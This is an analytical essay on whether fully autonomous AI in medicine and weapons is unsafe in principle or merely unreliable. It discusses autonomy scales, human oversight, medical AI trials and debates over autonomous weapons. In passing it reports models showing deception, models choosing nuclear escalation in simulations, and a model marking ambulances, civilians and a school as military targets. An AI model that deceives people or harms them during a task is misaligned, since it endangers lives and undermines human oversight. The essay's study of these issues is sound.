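# Full autonomy for AI in critical domains: unsafe in principle, or only unreliable?

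## What "useless", "unreliable" and "unsafe in principle" mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is fully autonomous when it selects and carries out consequential actions and no person approves them or can stop them in time. People argue about full autonomy most in critical domains, which are areas where an error can kill, injure, or cause large or irreversible loss, such as medicine, weapons, transport, power and finance. Opponents of full autonomy in these domains give different kinds of reasons, and evidence that answers one may not answer another.

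Suppose a hospital installs a system to dose heparin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting. The system reads each patient's weight and blood results and sets the rate of the infusion pump, and nobody signs off on the rate. A patient who gets too little heparin may form a clot, and one who gets too much may bleed to death. A pharmacist objects that the system does not help, because patients do no better on its doses than they did on the printed chart the nurses used before. An intensive-care doctor grants that it helps on average, but has seen it set a rate ten times too high, and thinks this happens too often for the hospital to let it control a pump without supervision. A nurse thinks the hospital should not let it control a pump without supervision, however rarely it errs.

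None of these objections follows from another. A system that copied the printed chart without error would be useless but perfectly reliable. A system that prevented clots in many patients but gave a fatal overdose once in ten thousand doses would be useful, though perhaps too unreliable to run alone, and someone could object to it for that reason only. The nurse's objection would still apply to a system that outperformed every doctor in the building and had no overdose on record. The doctor's and the nurse's positions are easy to confuse because both recommend today that a person stay in charge of the pump. They would disagree about this only if the system improved.

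The objections also call for different evidence. The hospital would test whether the system helps by dosing some patients with it and similar patients from the chart, then counting clots and bleeds in both groups. A trial of a thousand patients could show a clear benefit and contain no tenfold overdose, so it would do little to settle whether the system errs too often. For that, the hospital needs to know how frequent and severe errors are when nobody is checking, over many more doses. It must also decide how many errors it will tolerate, perhaps using the staff's own error rate as the yardstick. Error counts don't bear on the nurse's claim, because the nurse grants for the sake of argument that errors may be as rare as anyone likes.

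A contingent objection is one that a stated improvement in the system, or in the evidence about it, would remove. An in-principle objection is one that no improvement in measured performance would remove. The simplest way to tell which kind one is facing is to ask the objector what would change their mind. The doctor can answer with a number. (If the doctor then lowers the number every time the system reaches it, the objection was probably never about the number.)

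### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether or not the system performs as specified. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the American standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, makes the same distinction, using definitions from international standards. It also distinguishes both from accuracy, which is how close results are to the true values, and from robustness, which is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances. A heparin system that always follows its dosing rule is reliable, but if the rule is wrong for some patients, the system will consistently harm them. A system that breaks down every afternoon is unreliable, but it may hurt nobody if each breakdown sounds an alarm and a nurse takes over at once.

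Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means something only when it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. For the heparin system, someone must first decide whether a rate five per cent too high counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues would also count unacceptable processes as failures, so the system fails if it reaches a correct dose by reading the wrong patient's chart, but behaves reliably if it stops and calls a doctor because its information is incomplete. The operating conditions might be adult patients on one ward with recent blood results. If the hospital then moves the system to the children's ward, the old evidence no longer covers it because of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or testing and the conditions of use. The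 old evidence also no longer covers the system after a software update.

On this view, an average score on a standard test measures a system's capability, what it can do, but not its reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose mathematical measures of reliability, including one for consistency. They run each task several times, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. Suppose two heparin systems each get 90 per cent of doses right. One gets the dose wrong every time for patients with failing kidneys, a tenth of the total, and never for anyone else, so *p* is always 0 or 1 and the score is 1. The other gets the dose wrong a tenth of the time for every patient, so *p* is 0.9 and the score is 0.64. The hospital can send the kidney patients to a doctor and let the consistent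 system handle the rest, but with the erratic system it can't tell which patients to send.

Rabanser and colleagues list three more dimensions of reliability: robustness, predictability (whether the system's stated confidence matches its actual record), and safety. They use "safety" to mean only how bad the consequences are when a system fails, so they count it as part of reliability, whereas NIST treats it as a separate property. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that the system breaks a constraint and the average severity when it does, with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They leave this score out of the overall average because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. The score itself can also hide differences that would matter to a hospital. A system that commits a mild violation in 4 per cent of doses scores 0.99, and so does one that commits the most severe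 kind in 1 per cent.

### Four meanings of "in principle"

The nurse's objection is still vague, because "unsafe in principle" can mean at least four things.

"Unsafe in principle" can mean that no possible system could be safe, a claim that a single safe machine would refute. The claim is hard to defend for a job as narrow as running a pump, but more plausible where nobody can list the situations in advance, as on a battlefield. Anyone who makes it also has to say how safe is safe enough. If "safe" means never making errors, then no doctor is safe either, and the objection is not specific to machines.

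A more modest claim is that no system of the present kind could be safe. Many current systems run on large language models, which learn to produce text from existing text and sometimes hallucinate, presenting false or invented output as if it were correct. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) classes some risks as inherent, meaning that they arise from the limits of the underlying model and are present at any level of autonomy. A nurse who reasons this way will not care about a better score from the same kind of model, but might accept a controller of a different design. Anyone making the claim has to explain why every system of this kind must have the fault. Even a long list of failures by particular models is not enough, because a fault that was merely common would produce such a list too.

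The nurse may instead think that a system might be safe but that nobody could show that it is. This is a claim about what people can know. If one pump runs under a safe system and another under a system that will fail badly on some rare combination of drugs, both may have clean records after a year, and the hospital can't tell which is which. A longer record may not help much if the vendor keeps changing the software. Other evidence might help, such as a proof about the program or a way to inspect how it reaches a dose.

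Finally, the nurse may hold that handing over the decision would be wrong even if it harmed no one. Perhaps the hospital owes the patient a decision by someone who can answer for it. This is a moral claim, so a clean record would not refute it. Other facts can sometimes matter. If the nurse objects only that nobody would answer for the machine's doses, a rule that makes a named doctor answerable for them might meet the objection, but no such rule would satisfy a nurse who thinks a person must actually make the judgement.

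An objection can be in-principle in one respect and contingent in another. Some people distrust the present kind of system, or think nobody could demonstrate its safety. Better performance figures would not remove their objection, but a new design or a new form of proof might. People who would not be persuaded by any test result often sound as if nothing would persuade them.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) mixes these meanings. It rejects the suggestion that its prohibition might lapse after some period, on the ground that some of its arguments have no time limit. That sounds like an objection to any possible system. But much of its support comes from fifteen recent pieces of evidence of misaligned values and other risks, including deception, and this evidence concerns existing models. To extend the objection to future systems, the paper argues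 that systems that learn from human data inherit human faults such as prejudice and deceit, which humans have not shed over the generations. Even if that is right, it would not rule out a machine built in some other way. The argument therefore better supports a claim about the present kind of system, if "present" is read broadly enough to cover all systems that learn from human data.

### Who decides what

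In this debate, autonomy refers to how people and a system divide decisions between them, not to consciousness or free will. Researchers have drawn up several scales of autonomy, which do not all measure the same division.

Mitchell and colleagues, of the AI company Hugging Face, argue that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control to AI agents. These agents are software that makes plans to suit its situation in environments that are not fully predictable. Mitchell and colleagues grade such systems on five levels, by how far a model determines what a computer program does. The table lists the levels, with the heparin system adapted to illustrate each one.

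| Level | What the model controls | What people control | The heparin system at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's flow | Everything | Prints a summary of the blood results |
| Router | When a function runs | How functions work | Sends the case to the printed chart or to a pharmacist |
| Tool call | How a function runs | Which functions run | Picks a rate and passes it to the pump |
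| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist | Orders blood tests and adjusts the rate until it judges the treatment complete |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code | Nothing | Writes and runs a new program for the pump |

The scale does not specify whether anyone checks the result. At the tool-call level, two steps below the top, the heparin system chooses a rate and sends it to the pump. If no person approves that rate or could stop it in time, the system has full autonomy over the dose.

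*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names each level after the role left to the user. An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any moment. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences to an agent that leads, and can pause it and ask for changes, but may have no means of taking over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or when an action needs approval. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

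To show that the level of autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe one agent, with the same model, tools and computer throughout, that is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since the release of ChatGPT. When the user is an operator, the user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises what the user finds. When the user is an observer, the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis, and the user contributes only the request. These are sketches of how an agent could work and report no experiment, but they establish that autonomy can vary while capability stays the same.

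Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly insist on separating the autonomy people grant a system from how reliably the system uses it. A system with broad permissions may perform badly, and a very capable one may work under close supervision. The hospital can therefore respond to an unreliable system today by granting it less autonomy, without waiting for better software. If the software does improve, the system becomes more autonomous only when someone decides to stop checking the doses.

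Feng and colleagues also propose a test. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds human involvement round by round until the agent passes a set threshold, and assigns a level according to the help it needed. The test measures the least help the system can manage with on those tasks, which depends on its capability. It doesn't measure how much help the hospital provides. An opponent who says that a system is not reliable enough to act alone is objecting that the hospital provides less help than the system needs.

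A third quantity is agency, which Feng and colleagues use to mean the range of actions open to the system. Their example is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, so it has high autonomy and low agency. A heparin system that can adjust one pump between two modest rates is similar. A system has bounded autonomy if it acts alone only within limits set in advance on tasks, conditions and actions, and hands over or stops outside them. The heparin system has bounded autonomy if it acts alone for adults with recent blood results and calls a doctor in every other case.

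Two older phrases describe the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each consequential action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts without approval, but a person monitors it and can intervene. Neither matches a single role on the scale that Feng and colleagues propose. Their approver is in the loop only if the agent asks about every consequential action, and they note that an agent may be unable to tell which actions those are. A nurse acting as their observer is on the loop if the nurse is watching and can reach the switch before an overdose does harm. If the nurse only reads the log the next morning, the system had full autonomy overnight. Their "user" can also be another AI system, so an agent may have an approver even though no human approves anything. Experiments are needed to find out how much protection a human approver gives, partly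 because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they have reason to doubt it.

### "Fully autonomous" in different papers

Some engineers avoid the word "autonomous". Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), a trade magazine, quoted one who said the profession's standard vocabulary for automated driving had discouraged the word from the start, because it can suggest that a vehicle governs itself. Writers on AI still use it, and they use "fully autonomous" for different things.

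Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code beyond constraints that people have set. Adewumi and colleagues use a scale that Bernard Zeigler published in 1990. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that others give it, one at the middle level adapts to changes in its environment, and one at the top level develops its own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous when it is at the top level and lacks responsible human oversight. For Feng and colleagues, full autonomy means that the user has no way to take part except by using the off-switch.

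Suppose the hospital runs its heparin pump overnight with nobody watching. Engineers wrote its code and doctors chose its target, so it is not fully autonomous as either Mitchell and colleagues or Adewumi and colleagues use the phrase. Yet it doses patients without approval, and nobody is in a position to intervene. The hospital's director could agree with the titles of both papers and still switch the pump on, while the nurse could cite the same titles against it. This part of their disagreement is about what "fully autonomous" means, and it would end once each of them said whether they meant writing code, choosing goals or acting without approval.

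A real disagreement would probably remain. Mitchell and colleagues hold that risk grows as people cede control, well before a system writes its own code. Adewumi and colleagues think weapons that can adapt to their environment but can't set their own objectives already pose an existential threat if no responsible person oversees them. Neither group would likely approve the unattended pump merely because it falls outside their definition of full autonomy.

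## The claim that AI does not work

The pharmacist opposes the heparin system because patients do no better on it than on the printed chart. This is the simplest of the objections. If the pharmacist is right, a hospital has no reason to accept any risk from the system, so nobody needs to work out how often it errs. Few published critics say that AI in general brings no benefit. The best known are criticizing particular systems, and some of what they mean by "does not work" is closer to the doctor's complaint about errors.

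### Which systems the critics mean

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that AI systems already in use often do not work. They think scholars and lawmakers ask whether such systems are fair, explainable or too powerful without first asking whether they work. They started with a public database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology itself had led to the reported harm. They used these cases to define four classes of failure.

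| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible task | The data have no real connection to what the system predicts, or nobody can get data that would | Software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face |
| Engineering failure | Developers choose a poor design, build it badly or leave out a safeguard | An Idaho formula for disability benefits, whose makers had to throw out two-thirds of their records as faulty |
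| Post-deployment failure | Changed conditions, attackers or unplanned uses defeat the system | A Google search on what to do during a seizure, which returned advice on what not to do |
| Communication failure | Sellers overstate or misdescribe what the system can do | Amazon's face-recognition service, which the company promoted with match thresholds of 80 or 85 per cent and later said police should set at 95 or 99 |

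Only one kind of failure, attempting an impossible task, would occur with any AI. Raji and colleagues count predictive policing as such a task because it would need accurate records of when and where crimes happen, and police records depend on which victims report crimes and where officers patrol. Better engineering, testing or honesty could prevent the other kinds, and some of the products involved were probably useful. Nest Labs sold a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could silence with a wave of the hand, then discovered that the sensor could switch the alarm off by accident. A household might well be safer with that alarm than with none, but the alarm lacked a safeguard, so the complaint is about safety.

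The 283 cases can't show how often AI fails, because Raji and colleagues selected them because something had failed. All of them predate the release of ChatGPT, but the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced the classification in a discussion of general-purpose AI.

In *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue more narrowly that predictive AI often does not work at all. By this they mean software designed to predict what will happen to a person, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. AI Snake Oil's *A sneak peek into the book* names three such products: HireVue, for judging job applicants; EAB Navigate, for predicting which students will drop out; and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for predicting which children are at risk of maltreatment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the progress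 of generative AI, which produces text and images, "genuine and remarkable", though they consider the products immature and unreliable. They compare using the word "AI" for such different technologies to having only the word "vehicle" for bikes, trucks and spacecraft, so that people argue without noticing that they mean different things.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that prediction tools lack information they need. Suppose three defendants have the same age, number of past offences and family history. One is remorseful, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third intends to complete the crime. A tool that uses only what the three have in common must give them the same score. More computing power does not supply the missing information. Narayanan and Kapoor say the evidence suggests that criminal risk tools are only slightly more accurate than guessing.

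In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, Inzlicht objects that the software should be compared with the people who would otherwise decide, and holds that it is usually better. He is right about the comparison, since a tool that barely beats guessing might still beat a judge. But to find out whether it does, each tool has to be tested against human decision-makers on the same cases. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that automating these decisions leaves nobody accountable for them, a problem such a test would not address.

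The argument does not easily apply to the heparin pump. The pump's software predicts how a patient's blood will respond to a drug, and the next blood test shows whether the prediction was right. Software that reads an X-ray looks for a tumour that is either there or not, so it does not have to predict how a person's life will go.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna sound the most sweeping. Publishers Weekly's review of their book, *The AI Con* (2025), quotes them as writing that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality". In the book, they direct much of this criticism at the label "AI", which they call a marketing term that lumps together five kinds of automation: making decisions about people, classifying things, recommending things, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. They accept that some machine-learning tools are worth using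 if they have a well-defined job, thorough testing and suitable training data, such as software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the most attention.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Swedish researchers tested such a tool in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's breast X-rays, which is the standard procedure. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.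 The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers designed the trial to establish that this rate was no more than 20 per cent higher with AI. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI met that standard. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI lowered the rate. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announced a 12 per cent reduction, which is more than these figures support.

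The evidence of benefit comes from the other outcomes. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a rise of 29 per cent, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1, which was not statistically significant according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. In the final results, sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

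Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced more than two years later, and finding those early could save lives, but others might never have caused trouble, and finding those exposes women to unnecessary treatment. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the additional cancers were invasive but small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would help settle this. Even if the extra detections turned out to be worth little, a program that cuts radiologists' reading by almost half with no clear loss is useful, and that is enough to refute a general claim that AI does not work in medicine.

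At least one radiologist still read every examination. The program had some autonomy, since it decided without approval which women's X-rays got a second reader, but it could not clear anyone by itself, and that restriction probably mattered. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports on a model with the same ten-point scale, tested on Norwegian data. With the older version, 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had detected received a score of 10. A hospital that let it clear every examination below 10 would therefore have missed about one in eight of the cancers that its radiologists caught. However, 45.0 per cent of interval cancers, which screening had missed, also received a 10. Radiologists and software miss different cancers, and MASAI measured what they achieve together.

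### Trials that found no clear benefit

Other medical AI has done less well. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients in these clinics, to use the electronic record system with or without a large language model. A panel of experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. The panel found that it had failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the group with the model and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the group without it.

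After statistical adjustment, the odds of treatment failure with the model were 0.77 times those without it, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The model could therefore have substantially reduced failures, made no difference, or slightly increased them. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that the estimate was imprecise even with 9,691 patients. The trial's conclusion is that any benefit is probably modest.

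A system can also fail to help because people don't use it. Hinze's *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* describes a British trial in which researchers assigned 96 general practices to receive AI stethoscopes and training, and 109 to carry on as usual. Giving practices the device did not significantly increase the detection of heart disease. Doctors used it for nearly 13,000 examinations in a year, in practices with about 702,000 registered patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*.

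The researchers found heart failure 2.33 times as often in patients whom doctors had actually examined with the device as in similar patients in the control group. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that this comparison is no longer randomised, so it depends on how well the researchers matched the patients. The algorithm may work well when a doctor uses the stethoscope on a patient, but handing out the stethoscopes did not work as a way of finding heart disease across a country.

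### How useless and useful systems do harm

Raji and colleagues observe that anyone who fears AI will work too well must first assume that it works. This is true of the fear they had in mind, of an agent so intelligent that people lose control of it. Other dangers do not depend on that assumption, because a system that does not work can hurt the people who rely on it and others whose lives depend on those people.

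Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an 85-year-old American woman whose insurer stopped paying for her care after 17 days because software had predicted that she would be ready to leave by then. She was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help. In both cases, people were harmed because an institution acted on the software's output. If the institutions had ignored that output, the software would have done little harm beyond wasting some money.

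A useless system in a hospital can also displace better care. Hundreds of hospitals installed a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers later found that its risk estimates were poorly calibrated in other hospitals. If nurses check a patient less often because the alarm is silent, and a silent alarm is no indication that the patient is free of sepsis, the patient is worse off than with no alarm.

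The danger with a useful system comes from its good record. A nurse would keep checking the heparin system if its rate were wrong every third time. But after finding the rate right 500 times, the nurse has little reason to check it again, and the tenfold error may come on the next dose.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* suggests how this can happen. It covers 16 clinics in Kenya that used such a system in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 medical records and judged that the system's guidance matched local guidelines in 99 per cent of them. They also found that it had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 cases, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 other cases, the system had fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first notes. It may well have done more good than harm, though the reviewers judged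 notes and not patients' outcomes. The study also did not test why clinicians accepted the bad advice. They may have trusted the system because it had been reliable elsewhere, or they may have lacked time or knowledge.

### A critic who thinks AI is useful and untrustworthy

The psychologist Gary Marcus has criticised large language models for years, and people often take him to mean that they are useless. The journalist Casey Newton's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* (Platformer, December 2024) divides critics into those who say AI "is fake and sucks" and those who say it is real and dangerous. Newton associated Marcus with the first camp, but admitted that Marcus does not say exactly that. Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that this is a false choice. He said that he uses speech recognition and GPS navigation almost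 every day, and that language models are both overrated and already dangerous. He warned, for example, that an army could choose targets with a model known to hallucinate. A year later he was still calling the models useful, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), but said that nobody can really align them, meaning make them dependably act as people intend.

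Marcus (2026) returned to weapons in *Code Red for Humanity?*, written in February, when the US Department of War was demanding unrestricted use of Anthropic's models. He wrote that it could be catastrophic to put unreliable generative AI into weapon systems "without humans in the loop". He argues that the models are nowhere near reliable enough to make life-or-death decisions, which is the intensive-care doctor's objection to the heparin system, but he does not deny that they could help an army. He also calls the models' problems of trust inherent and expects better AI to come from combining language models with other methods, so his objection is partly to the present kind of system.

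His new evidence was a set of simulated nuclear crises in which, according to a press report he cites, several models chose the nuclear option in 95 per cent of cases. This supports his conclusion better than it supports his reason for it. A model that escalates in nearly every crisis is being consistent, and it would be unsafe to put in charge of weapons even if it never hallucinated. (These were also simulations, and models might behave differently in a real command system.)

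### What a success or a failure proves

Newton's evidence that AI is real included the 300 million people who then used ChatGPT every week. That is good evidence against the claim that nobody has a use for chatbots, but Marcus could accept the figure and still want a person to approve each strike. MASAI likewise does not answer a radiologist's objection to letting software clear women unaided, because no woman in the trial had her X-rays read by software alone. People who treat every objection as a denial that AI works tend to respond with more proof that it works, without addressing the objection.

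Opponents make the reverse mistake when they cite a disappointing trial as proof of danger. The Kenyan trial gives a clinic a reason not to spend much on the language model, but an independent review of the adverse events found no sign that the model was causing harm.

Opponents who rely on failed demonstrations also risk losing their argument when a newer model succeeds. Marcus published questions that OpenAI's early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered absurdly, and Newton notes that their successor GPT-4 got them all right. Marcus replies that newer models may have learned his published examples and still miss slight variations on them. He may be right, but to show it he would need to ask new questions of the same type and count how many the models get wrong. If someone had opposed giving a language model control of a weapon only because it failed the original questions, they would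 have had no objection left once GPT-4 passed.

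## The claim that AI is not yet reliable enough to act alone

The intensive-care doctor's objection, that the heparin system makes tenfold errors too often to run a pump unsupervised, rests on three premises:

1. A system that controls the pump alone needs a reliability of at least R on this ward.
2. The present system falls short of R.
3. A system that falls short of R should not control the pump alone.

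It follows that the present system should not control the pump alone. People usually add "until it reaches R", but the premises show only that reaching R is necessary for acting alone, not that it is sufficient.

R has to be a number, and someone has to specify which errors it counts. Rabanser and colleagues give examples from older industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and a demanding international standard for safety equipment requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. Neither figure counts minor faults. The hospital might likewise tolerate a rate five per cent too high every day, but a tenfold overdose no more than once in a million doses. People who say that AI is not reliable enough rarely name a figure. They can still be right if systems are too unreliable to meet any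 sensible figure, but naming one matters more as systems improve.

"Falls short of R" is also ambiguous. If tests have found too many overdoses, the vendor has to improve the system. If nobody has tested the system, it may already be good enough, but the hospital has to test it to find out, which is hard when the errors that matter are rare.

People seldom state the premise that a system below R should not act alone, and it can be false. Suppose the hospital tolerates one tenfold overdose per million doses, the system gives one per 100,000, and the night staff alone give one per 20,000. The system falls short of R, yet patients would be safer with it than with the staff. The doctor could reply that staff who check the system's doses would give fewer overdoses than either alone. If they would not, the doctor would have to relax the standard or admit that the objection is not about overdoses.

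### Amodei on fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the US Department of War wanted Anthropic to permit any lawful use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to permit their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those that select and attack targets without any human involvement.

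Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to run them, not because he opposed the weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and that partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, were already vital to defending democracy. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on improving the systems' reliability, and that the department had not accepted. He evidently thought that more reliable systems could remove his objection.

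Amodei also wrote that, without proper oversight, nobody can rely on fully autonomous weapons to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day, and that the guardrails they need don't exist today. This may be the same objection, if poor judgment is one way the models are unreliable. But a weapon could recognise tanks almost perfectly and still fire on one whose crew was trying to surrender, because its designers had specified only that it should find and destroy tanks. Recognising tanks more accurately would not prevent that. If Amodei meant this kind of failure, reaching R would not be enough.

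He did not say what the oversight would involve. It can't be a person approving each strike, since he defines these weapons as having no human in the loop. He may have meant limits on where and when a weapon can attack, or a commander who can recall it. People could build either, so this objection also looks like one that could be overcome, though that would take better guardrails as well as a better model. The statement offers little support for the view that only a person may decide to kill.

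Amodei objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, calling it incompatible with democratic values. He did not suggest that it would become acceptable if the models made fewer mistakes, and more accurate surveillance would presumably be worse.

The statement contains no test results and no figure for how reliable a weapon would need to be. Even if the department had accepted the offer of joint research, it would not have known what result would satisfy Anthropic.

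The lawsuits that followed have not settled this either. In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The designations allowed the government to stop its contractors from using Claude. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

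The majority in Washington held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that its reasons for restricting Claude were irrelevant. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for weapons. Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the full court would probably grant one.

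### Cummings and the moratorium on generative AI in weapons

Mary Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University and a former US Navy fighter pilot, wants a broader restriction. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning, she calls generative AI "inherently unreliable" and wants governments and other organisations to prohibit its use to control or guide any weapon. She asks only for a moratorium, to last until researchers can predict hallucinations and developers have access to real-world test facilities, so her objection does not seem to be one of principle.

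These positions are compatible because Cummings considers hallucinations inherent in the model but wants people to make the whole machine around it reliable. She thinks nobody can eliminate hallucinations, a claim for which some researchers have offered mathematical proofs, but that people might learn when to expect them. In her example, if shadows in tunnels make a self-driving car's vision software more likely to detect objects that aren't there, the car could brighten its headlights in tunnels. That would make the car safer even though the software would still have the fault.

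Cummings starts from the uncertainty of war. In 1991 American aircraft bombed an Iraqi factory with a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. The United States said the sign was a ruse and the factory made biological weapons, and people still disagree about whether it was a legitimate target. Cummings argues that generative AI cannot reason reliably about such cases, and that its hallucinations add to the uncertainty. She does not think supervision can make up for this, because weapons act too fast and operators who receive a stream of false information under time pressure are likely to start following the machine without question. She concludes that generative AI should not control weapons until its errors become predictable.

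Much of Cummings's evidence about reasoning comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. She cites studies in which it produced a successful plan in about 12 per cent of attempts, and found a route on a grid in 10.3 per cent, or 14.7 per cent with a technique meant to help it picture the grid. She chose GPT-4 because it was the most recent model with many published studies of its reasoning, not counting preprints. That standard is defensible, but companies release new models every few months, so it limits the evidence to old ones. Her figures show that GPT-4 was unfit to plan an attack, but not that the fault is inherent in generative AI.

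A newer test of current models supports her conclusion better. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes an experiment published in November 2026 by Vals AI, an American evaluation firm. The researchers showed models computer-generated drone images of battlefields and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances and medics as targets, and in one scene it marked 14 civilians. Several models marked soldiers who were surrendering.

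The researchers also used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. American missiles had reportedly hit that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, most of them schoolchildren.

These figures depend on how willing a model is to mark anything and how well it can tell a school from a barracks. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 92 per cent of its satellite responses, compared with 6 per cent for Opus 4.5, released a year earlier. A model that marks nothing will never mark a school, but it may be no better at recognising one. If OpenAI's models did recognise the school, not all generative AI makes this error. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable". Since October, its rules have barred people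 from using Claude to build any targeting software, which goes further than Amodei's February objection to full autonomy.

Cummings also relies on the premise that neural networks are non-deterministic, by which she means they give a different output each time they run, even on the same input. She charts AI systems by how badly people could be hurt and how non-deterministic the system is, and places generative AI in weapons at the dangerous end of both scales. But a trained neural network is a fixed calculation, so the same input gives the same result if the computer does the arithmetic in the same order.

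A language model's output varies between runs mainly because the software around the network usually picks each word at random from those to which the network assigns a high probability. Engineers can switch this off in many models by setting the temperature parameter to zero. Rabanser and colleagues list some causes of the remaining variation. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Engineers can remove this variation too, but doing so usually slows the model somewhat.

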